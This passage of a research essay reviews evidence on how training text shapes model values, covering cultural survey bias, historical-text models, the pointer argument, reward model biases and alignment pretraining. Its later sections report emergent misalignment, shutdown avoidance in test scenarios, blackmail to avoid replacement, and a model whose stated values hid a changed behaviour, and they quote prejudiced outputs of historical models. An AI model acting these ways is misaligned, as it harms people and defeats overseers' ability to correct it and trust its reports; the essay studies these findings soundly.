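A larger crawl reduces the bias only if it includes text from different people. In December 2024, Common Crawl started a project in which speakers of languages other than English suggest websites to add. This will help with communities whose websites the crawler missed, but not with those that have no websites. The web also contains some of the information needed to correct the bias, because researchers publish the results of representative surveys there. A model could learn from these results that people who write online differ from their neighbors who don't, at least on the questions the surveys cover.

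### How closely models match different countries

Since 2023, researchers have measured the resulting bias by asking models the questions that pollsters ask people. Nguyen and Ahmad review the early results in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026). Durmus and colleagues built a test called GlobalOpinionQA from World Values Survey and Pew Research Center questions, and found that models misrepresented views in some countries even when told to answer for those countries. In *Which Humans?*, Atari and colleagues found that models' answers to psychological tests were unusual by world standards and closest to those of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies.

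In 2024, Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on a cultural map of 107 countries, based on ten survey questions about topics such as trust, God, abortion and national pride. One axis runs from survival to self-expression values, and the other from traditional to secular values. The models were near English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and Tao and colleagues attributed this to the training data.

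Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the exercise with 12 models and 88 countries. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four from Chinese developers, all fell in the self-expression half. The lean therefore extends beyond American companies' models, although Chinese developers may train on much of the same web text, or on the output of American models.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used more questions, 144 from the World Values Survey, and data from 66 countries. They had each model estimate what percentage of people would choose each answer. For a question with N ordered answers, the score is

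1 − W/(N − 1),

where W is the average number of steps along the scale that people would have to move to turn the model's percentages into the country's. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but only 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. On a question with four answers, that is an average error of 0.31 steps for the United States and 0.64 for Egypt. The model matched Mongolia and Slovakia well but did not match China especially well, so the amount of text in a country's language can't be the whole explanation.

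Chile's high score is less impressive than it looks, because Liu and colleagues found that the average of all the countries' answers resembled Chile's more closely than DeepSeek-R1's answers did. Almost any model will score fairly well on a country whose opinions are near this average. DeepSeek-R1 matched some developed countries better than the average did, but it matched most other countries worse.

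All of these studies tested assistants, so human raters could have produced some of the lean. Johnson and colleagues provide rare evidence from a base model, an early version of GPT-3 that they had access to in 2021. More than 93% of its training data was in English. They asked it to summarize laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries. Its summaries presented Australia's gun policy as a threat to liberty and a humanitarian appeal by the German chancellor Angela Merkel as a call for immigration control. It summarized United Nations documents more faithfully, perhaps because diplomats from many countries had agreed on the wording.

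This suggests that the lean was present before post-training. But the study is a set of examples, with no count of how often such changes occur. GPT-3 was also poor at following instructions, so it may have continued an Australian law with the kind of comment that accompanies gun-control news on American websites. That would still reflect its corpus, but it would not show that the model had misinterpreted the law.

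### Are surveys of models reliable?

Models can change their answers when only the format of a question changes. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options, or had the model reply with a number instead of words. These changes frequently moved a model's answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was the standard deviation among the answers of 15 countries. Khan et al. also found that a model's closeness to a culture on some dimensions was a poor guide to its closeness on others.

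Nguyen and Ahmad express the problem as a ratio of noise to signal:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt)/σ_culture.

The first term is how much a model's answer varies across repeats of the same question, the second is how much it varies across rewordings of the instructions, and the third is how much the average answers of different models vary. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. Switching from a neutral tone to a friendly or combative one moved one model, Mistral-7B, by up to 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between countries.

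These are good reasons to distrust a claim that one model is closer to Swedish values and another to Canadian ones, but weaker reasons to doubt that models as a group lean toward the West. In this ratio, σ_culture measures how far the models differ from one another, not from the world's countries. If every model had the same Western lean, σ_culture would be close to zero and the ratio would be very large, even though the lean was real.

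Averages over many questions also seem steadier than single answers. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options, each model's scores for the different countries correlated at 0.966 or higher with its original scores. Asking for percentages may also have helped, since a model then doesn't have to pick one answer when opinion is divided.

### Asking in another language or for another country

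Durmus and colleagues found that translating questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish did not bring a model's answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. This is unexpected if a corpus contains the views of people in Egypt or China and the model only defaults to American ones. A strong enough clue should then lead the model to express the other views, and few clues are as strong as the language of the question.

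Liu and colleagues got better results with eight languages and ten countries. Using the local language improved the match in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. They suggest that the earlier experiment's results may have been worse because it read opinions from a single model's next-token probabilities. The table shows their scores for two countries, averaged over the models they tested.

| Prompt | China | Germany |
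|---|---|---|
| English | 0.812 | 0.841 |
| Local language | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| English, with an instruction to answer as someone from the country | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| Local language and the instruction | 0.859 | 0.877 |
| The same, with five examples of real survey results | 0.877 | 0.890 |

The local language and the instruction together removed about a quarter of the error for each country. The models had therefore learned more about Chinese and German opinion than their default answers showed. The error fell further in the last row, but there the examples gave the models new information, since they were real data about the country's opinions.

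Some of the improvement might come from recalling published results, because the World Values Survey's reports are on the web. Those results would still count as information in the corpus, but recalling them would not help with questions that haven't been included in any survey.

When models are told to answer as someone from a particular country, such as Egypt, the survey evidence more often shows them understating national differences than producing caricatures. According to *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models' answers for different countries clustered near the middle of almost every cultural scale, while the real countries were much further apart. Khan and colleagues found that even carefully optimized prompts produced erratic patterns of answers that did not resemble any human population's. Prompting evidently recovers part of a missing view, but without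 survey data it would be hard to tell which part.

### Moral judgments in six languages

Surveys measure general opinions, but an assistant usually has to judge particular cases. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on moral cases in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They translated two English collections, including ETHICS, and one Chinese collection. For a fourth collection, UniMoral, people made judgments separately in each of the six languages, so translation could not distort them.

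The researchers measured success with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. On UniMoral, the models' scores were:

| Language | F1 |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The models agreed with English speakers about English cases much more than with Hindi speakers about Hindi cases. On the Chinese collection, Russian scored highest, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind.

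The models' score of 0.32 on the Hindi cases does not show that the corpus lacks Hindi speakers' moral views. If the task is a choice between two acts that are right about equally often, random guessing would score about 0.5, so the lower score suggests that the models often misread the question or answered in the wrong form. The people who judged the Hindi cases may also have agreed less with one another, which would lower any model's score.

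The models' explanations varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues had a second model classify the reasoning of Qwen-3.5-27B, the most accurate of the 13. The most common approach was weighing consequences in five languages and duty in Hindi. But the models' choices on UniMoral had few connections to the moral concerns of the people who had judged the cases. Concern for care, for example, did not predict the models' choices in any language. Switching languages therefore changed the models' answers but did not reliably make them closer to local values.

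The researchers also looked for the source of the answers in the training text. They tested OLMo-2-32B, whose training data is public, with OLMoTrace, a tool that searches that data for exact matches to phrases in a model's response. Only about 3.1% of the tokens in the model's English responses belonged to matching passages, and the figures for other languages were similarly low. Correct and incorrect answers matched equally often. The model was therefore not simply copying moral explanations. Memorized verdicts are harder to rule out, because a verdict can be a single word.

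About 97% of the web pages that matched English responses were in English, and 89% of those that matched Chinese responses were in Chinese. An exact match to a Chinese phrase will nearly always be in a Chinese text, so these figures are weaker evidence of local influence than they seem. The tool could not have detected a judgment that the model learned from English pages and expressed in Chinese. The most frequent sources are more suggestive. For Arabic and Hindi responses, most of the ten web pages that matched most often were in English. Farid and colleagues caution that a match does not show that a document caused a judgment.

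### Text from the past

The web opened to the public in 1991, so older writing is on it only if someone digitized or quoted it. Common Crawl groups its yearly statistics by when it collected a page, so they don't show when the text was written. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) describes Talkie, a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930 in books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. That text would make up less than 2% of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

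Older text also comes from a narrower group of people. Yakura and colleagues point out that few people could write, publish and have their papers preserved, so the surviving text over-represents literate people with ties to institutions. A housemaid in 1850 is more likely to appear in her employer's letters or a court record than in her own words. Archives then lose some documents, libraries choose which ones to scan, and the software that converts the scans to text makes mistakes.

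Recent writing about the past is a poor substitute for writing from the past. Before one experiment began, 240 people in the United States and Britain rated how much people valued being kind, honest and good, both today and 100 years ago. They rated the past 0.6 to 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale. Surveys repeated over several decades show no such decline. If writers share this illusion, recent text will make people of a century ago seem more moral than they were.

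Current models appear to follow recent opinion. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with three successive waves of the World Values Survey, using 75 questions common to all three, and both models matched the latest wave best. This could reflect the growth of the web or the influence of present-day raters in post-training.

### Models trained only on old text

A modern model prompted to write as if it were 1930 can still draw on information about later events, so researchers have trained models from scratch on text from before a cut-off date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several, with cut-offs from 1875 to 1930. The base model of Talkie, one such model, needs 1.14 bits to encode each byte (about one letter) of text from before its cut-off and 1.61 bits for later text. This increase reflects new inventions, events and spellings as well as new values, so it doesn't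 measure moral change alone.

Models trained on historical text reproduce the prejudices of their sources. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. When the researchers entered a period phrase about "the Jewish question", one model continued with a stock antisemitic character of the time, a tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger model invented population statistics in the style of a newspaper column. A neutral opening produced a birth notice. These are only a few samples, and the phrase about "the Jewish question" invited the topic. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model trained on classical Chinese text up to 1840, warns that the model repeats its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank.

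Yakura and colleagues compared Talkie and GPT-5.5 more systematically. They turned 12 old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support her. Each model completed each sentence 25 times with a judgment and a reason. The models' usual judgments were opposite for 10 of the 12 sentences. In Talkie's completions, the death penalty was justifiable for murder, and marriage between people of different races was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage."

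The figure of 10 out of 12 can't be generalized to all moral questions, because the researchers chose contested subjects and drew four of the questions from topics on which public opinion has changed a lot. GPT-5.5's answers often took no side until the researchers forced a choice. The two models also differ in size and training, so the date of the text is not the only possible cause of the result.

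Talkie's answers are also not reliable evidence of opinion in 1930. Eight of the questions came from Gallup polls, which began in 1935. Talkie's usual judgment agreed with the majority in the oldest available poll on five of the eight, and coin tosses would match at least that many 36% of the time. Some of the disagreement may reflect real changes in opinion, since the polls are later than the model's text, in some cases by decades. Talkie's developers have also released a model with the same design and training budget that learned from the modern web. Giving both models the same sentences would be a much fairer test of how much the date of the text matters.

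### Fixing values at one moment

If engineers in 1930 had built a powerful system and fixed its values to match the text of their day, then, judging by Talkie, it might still be discouraging interracial marriage. More text from 1930 would not have helped, because the bias came from the period. One participant who had talked to Talkie wondered "what we believe now that future generations will find shocking." Today's engineers face the same problem with their own period's text, and they cannot see which of its views are mistaken.

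However, text also preserves dissent, as in the earlier example of the abolitionists. In 1930 people were already writing in defense of racial equality and women's right to work. A corpus that covers several centuries records how opinions changed and what people said while changing them. It could therefore contain information about the direction of moral change that text from a single year lacks.

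ProgressGym, a set of tests that Qiu and colleagues published in 2024, uses nine centuries of text and 18 historical language models to test whether an algorithm can keep up with changing values and predict the next change. But the next change may be for the worse, so an accurate prediction can be a terrible recommendation. For example, an algorithm that extended the trend in German newspapers from 1925 to 1935 would have accurately predicted the spread of Nazi values.

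Yakura and colleagues suggest building models with training cut-offs spaced between 1900 and 2000. Researchers could then ask each model which accepted practices people would later condemn, and compare its answers with later surveys. If the models did better than chance, that would mean the text of each period contained some information about moral views that most of its writers did not yet hold. A failure would be much less informative, as with Soares's proposed test on text from before 1990.

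## How much is left to specify once a model has learned from the text?

A model that has learned from text from many groups and periods can represent many sets of values, so its developers have to pick one. Alignment researchers call the information that specifies that choice a pointer. If the model already holds detailed descriptions of the candidates, the pointer could be very short, because it only has to identify one of them.

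### Twenty bits from a corpus of trillions

Suppose a trained model can represent a million value systems, all equally likely. Each yes-or-no answer rules out half of them, so picking one takes

log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 bits.

At four letters per token and eight bits per letter, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens takes up 320 trillion bits. On these figures, the developers would add fewer than 32 bits, which is less than a ten-trillionth as much.

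The million is an invented number, and just twenty independent yes-or-no moral questions allow about that many combinations of answers. If value systems differed on 1,000 such questions, a pointer would need 1,000 bits. Candidates are rarely equally likely, and views that few people wrote about need longer pointers, as with the small communities discussed earlier. But 1,000 bits is only 125 characters of plain text, or about one sentence, so the argument doesn't depend much on the exact number.

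In the LessWrong essay *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, Roger Dearnaley attempted a more concrete estimate of how much information about people an AI system would need if it already had a language model and a copy of the web. The system would only have to be good enough to avoid disaster while it learned more. His low estimate came from zookeepers, who can keep a species alive after reading perhaps twenty thick books, or about 100 megabytes. His high estimate was a hundred textbooks on each of a hundred subjects, such as medicine and ecology, which might reach a terabyte with illustrations.

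That range is 800 million to 8 trillion bits, far more than 20. But Dearnaley was counting the contents of the books, many of which the system could already have. He suggests that developers might supply most of the material as a bibliography. Picking one book out of 100 million takes about 27 bits, so a list of 10,000 books would need about 270,000 bits, or 34 kilobytes. A commenter on the essay wrote more generally that specifying human values takes much less information for a system with a snapshot of the internet than for one starting from nothing. In the earlier notation, K(v|c) is much smaller than K(v). A reading list isn't a complete pointer, because it doesn't specify which book to follow when two disagree.

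Critics of the pointer argument reply that the ambiguity has to be resolved somewhere. A pointer is an index into a list, and pretraining needed information to produce the list. Kolmogorov's measure supports them, because

K(v) ≤ K(c) + K(v|c) + a small constant.

If human values are complex but a short description is enough to pick them out in a trained model, the rest of the information must have come from the training text. Specifying the values still requires that information, but the model learns it during pretraining.

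This reply is correct, but a bit from web text costs much less than a bit from a paid rater. People wrote the web for their own reasons, and developers train on it anyway to make capable models, so only the rater is an added expense. The reply is a stronger objection when the corpus has left something out. If no candidate on the list is right, developers have to describe what is missing, and the pointer may be as long as that description.

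The 20-bit figure therefore depends on the assumptions that the model represents the right values, that a short instruction can select them, and that they stay selected when later training or a difficult task favors different ones. The gaps in web text described earlier are reasons to doubt the first assumption. Experiments on how developers adapt models give evidence about the other two.

### How short are pointers in practice?

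Researchers have measured something close to the length of a pointer for tasks other than moral judgment. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, looked for the shortest program that gets a trained model to reach a given score. They define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model θ.

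The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of new parameters. The researchers used the model to compress prompts and examples, so text that the model predicts well adds few bits.

Some of the programs were very short. Without a program, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school math problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. Another, of 3,992 bits, greatly improved a smaller Olmo model's translations from English to French.

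The last few points took much longer programs. Raising Olmo3-32B's math score from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program of about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as long as the one that reached 72.2%. Another model, SmolLM3, reached its best math score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes. As with K, these lengths are only upper bounds. If values behave like these tasks, a short pointer may be enough to get most everyday cases right, while the hard cases require far more information.

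The unsupervised method ICM, described earlier, is consistent with the first half of that prediction. Its code and prompt would probably fit into a few kilobytes, and it got 96% of clear moral cases right with Mistral-7B. Nobody has measured how much more information it would need to get the contested cases right.

A short pointer can still be hard to find, just as a phone number has only about ten digits but a person who doesn't know it may have to ask a lot of people. Vergara-Browne and colleagues counted only the finished program, not the data they used to find it. A short pointer can also be a bad one, as Barnett's critics argued when they compared asking GPT-4 what is good to phoning a stranger.

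Post-training can put much of the pointer inside the model. Before post-training, Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best math score. Afterward, programs longer than 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. But post-training had included practice material for the same test, which could explain part of the change.

### Reward models that favor love or freedom

Developers often specify which values a model should follow by using a reward model, which itself starts out as a language model and is trained on human comparisons. If those comparisons fully determined its values, two reward models trained on the same comparisons would end up with similar values even if they started from different language models.

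Reward models trained on the same human comparisons don't always learn the same preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models that other developers had built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. In earlier work, members of the team had used reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same human comparisons.

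The new study used 54 versions of the question, half about the worst thing. It also used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (individual goals, as in "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, as in "love" and "friends"). For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did, and the pattern reversed for the worst thing.

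The difference was moderate, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43. Even the Llama-based models averaged more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers (3.7 against 2.3). The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and 0 agency words. "Freedom" and "love" therefore describe a difference in emphasis and don't mean that one family lacks a value the other has.

Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that the pretrained Llama and Gemma models assigned to these words, so the difference existed before any training on human comparisons. Meta and Google do not publish their full corpora, which makes it hard to tell whether the text, the filtering or some other part of training caused it.

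The researchers then trained their own reward models, starting from small versions of Llama and Gemma that already followed instructions. They used the same settings for both and varied the source and number of comparisons. With 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With a second dataset, they tried about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons. More data reduced the gap, but it took about 100,000 comparisons to reduce it substantially.

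That number doesn't always hold. Reward models based on a third family, Qwen, favored communion even more strongly than those based on Gemma, and 100,000 comparisons did not close their gap with either of the other two families. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed markedly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that developer used a technique that preserves more of the original model.

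These quantities are far larger than the pointer argument suggests. If a rater's choice matches the intended values 75% of the time, each comparison supplies at most 0.19 bits, so an ideal learner could in principle collect 20 bits from about 106 comparisons. But nobody chose the comparisons in these datasets to separate agency from communion. Most people comparing two answers to a coding question reveal nothing about love or freedom, and the starting model's leanings can persist on questions the comparisons don't settle. Ordinary training also uses information much less efficiently than an ideal learner.

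The study mainly tested one-word answers, so it doesn't tell us how much the two families would differ in judging a real case. But it does show that some values can stay close to where pretraining put them, even after training on a large set of human comparisons.

### A few examples can change a model's character

Other experiments changed models with far less data. In 2021, Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison of OpenAI further trained GPT-3 on 80 sample answers that reflected values they had chosen, in a project called PALMS. The samples totaled about 120 kilobytes, or just under a million bits. Human raters found that the retrained model's answers on sensitive topics matched the chosen values better, and the effect was stronger in larger models. This fits the idea that larger models had learned more from text and needed only a little further training to use it. However, the tests covered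 what GPT-3 wrote, and language models rarely acted on their own at the time.

A little further training can also bring out harmful behavior. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026), the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers said AI should enslave humanity. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

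A control experiment in an earlier paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, suggests that the apparent motive mattered more than the code. Betley's team added a harmless reason for the same kind of code, such as a request for examples to use in a security class. Training on this version did not make the model broadly hostile.

Simple arithmetic shows how narrow training could have such a wide effect. Suppose that a model initially gives odds of 1 to 999 that the assistant it is imitating is malicious, and that a malicious assistant is twice as likely as a helpful one to slip a flaw into someone's code. After ten such examples, the odds are 1,024 to 999, slightly better than even. If a teacher has asked for the flaws, a helpful assistant would provide them too, so the examples are no longer evidence of malice. On this account, the model already knew from text what a malicious character is, and the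 training only makes that character a more likely explanation of the examples.

Several studies have found signs of such a character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that four unrelated kinds of harmful training affected the same small set of directions in a model's internal activity, and that these directions existed before the harmful training began. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) identifies features of internal activity that grew stronger during harmful training, including some related to deception and manipulation. Strengthening single features made models that had behaved well give harmful answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in badly behaved models brought them almost back to normal. To look for the character's source, the researchers searched a million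 web documents for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

 

The change is probably less like flipping a switch than the arithmetic suggests. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to play an evil character produces a different pattern of harmful answers than harmful training does, which would be surprising if both simply turned on the same character.

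Harmful training can also be hard to undo. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which later training on harmless data made models look normal on general tests, but the models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original harmful training. Developers who relied on the general tests would have thought they had undone the harmful training.

A limited amount of training can bring out good characters as well as harmful ones. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic situations. The models improved on dozens of tests, including some outside the areas covered in training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

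### Adding text about well-behaved AI

If models learn characters from text, developers could change those characters by changing the text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied the material about AI in their training text. For some models, about 1% of the text was artificial documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI faced a temptation and behaved well or badly. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful but useful to the AI, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the base models chose the harmful action.

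| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios used to write the documents | Scenarios from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second column is the better test. For each scenario in the first column, the researchers generated an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI behaved well in a similar situation, so a model could do well on those scenarios by remembering the documents. They generated no such documents for the textbook scenarios in the second column.

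The advantage also remained after post-training. With a prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with documents about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. But the documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment. Because other language models wrote the documents, the improvement also doesn't show that ordinary web text contained the right example to follow.

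Results were less encouraging with a larger model. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers added the documents in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and then trained the model to reason. Documents about good and bad AI still produced different scores on Tice's multiple-choice scenarios, though the gap was smaller. On tests where the model acted as an agent, average scores were about the same whether the model had been trained on documents about good AI, documents about bad AI or neither.

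Anthropic had more success with different material. Its *Teaching Claude why* (2026) describes tests in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Training on documents about the company's written principles for its Claude models, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, models that started out better behaved than others remained so throughout later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

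Explanations seemed to help more than examples alone. When Anthropic trained a model on examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the test, misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the examples to include the AI's ethical reasoning reduced it to 3%. So did 3 million tokens of conversations in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. Anthropic also concluded that the original misbehavior came largely from the pretrained model and that post-training had failed to correct it.

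The OpenAI and Anthropic results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI used only Tice's documents and left safety training out of the later stages, while Anthropic used its own documents and tested whether the gains lasted through training aimed at harmlessness. Text about good behavior may work best when later training encourages the same behavior.

### Knowing a charter and following it

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when later training conflicts with earlier training. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. A charter requires the AI to choose among qualified crews by criteria such as who has had the least work that year, regardless of price. The alternative is to hire the cheapest crew.

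After training on 190 million tokens of text about the charter, GLM-4.5-Air was shown 8,192 example assignments in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The examples fit both motives equally well, so the information about which one to follow came from the earlier text.

In a second version, the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the AI chose the cheapest crew over the charter's choice. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still knew the rules about as well as before and still claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit. Asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change.

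The 164 examples were the only ones that showed which motive should take priority, so the model's response was not unreasonable. A new employee who had read the company's rules but then saw colleagues break them to save money might also conclude that price came first. Worryingly, a developer could include 164 bad examples by accident without noticing.

The charter text also had limited effects on rules that the examples never covered. In another experiment, the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Text about the other two raised the rate at which two models followed them, from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for a Gemma model. The improvement was smaller when the text only described those two clauses and did not demonstrate them. This matters for human values because no set of examples can cover every situation an AI will face.

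These results make it harder to infer moral behavior from moral knowledge, but they don't show that the knowledge was missing. The model could recite the charter while ignoring it, so its failure is not evidence that the text lacked the rules. For the same reason, a base model's 96% accuracy on clear moral cases is weak evidence of how an assistant made from it would act when it could gain by breaking a rule.

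It is still unclear whether better text or training could make values last under pressure. Baines and colleagues relied mostly on one invented setting, usually ran each condition once, and expect that leading developers have better methods. Good test results are also hard to interpret because, as OpenAI notes, reading about AI safety might make a model better at recognizing tests rather than better behaved. Telling these apart would require evidence of how models behave when nothing suggests that anyone is checking.
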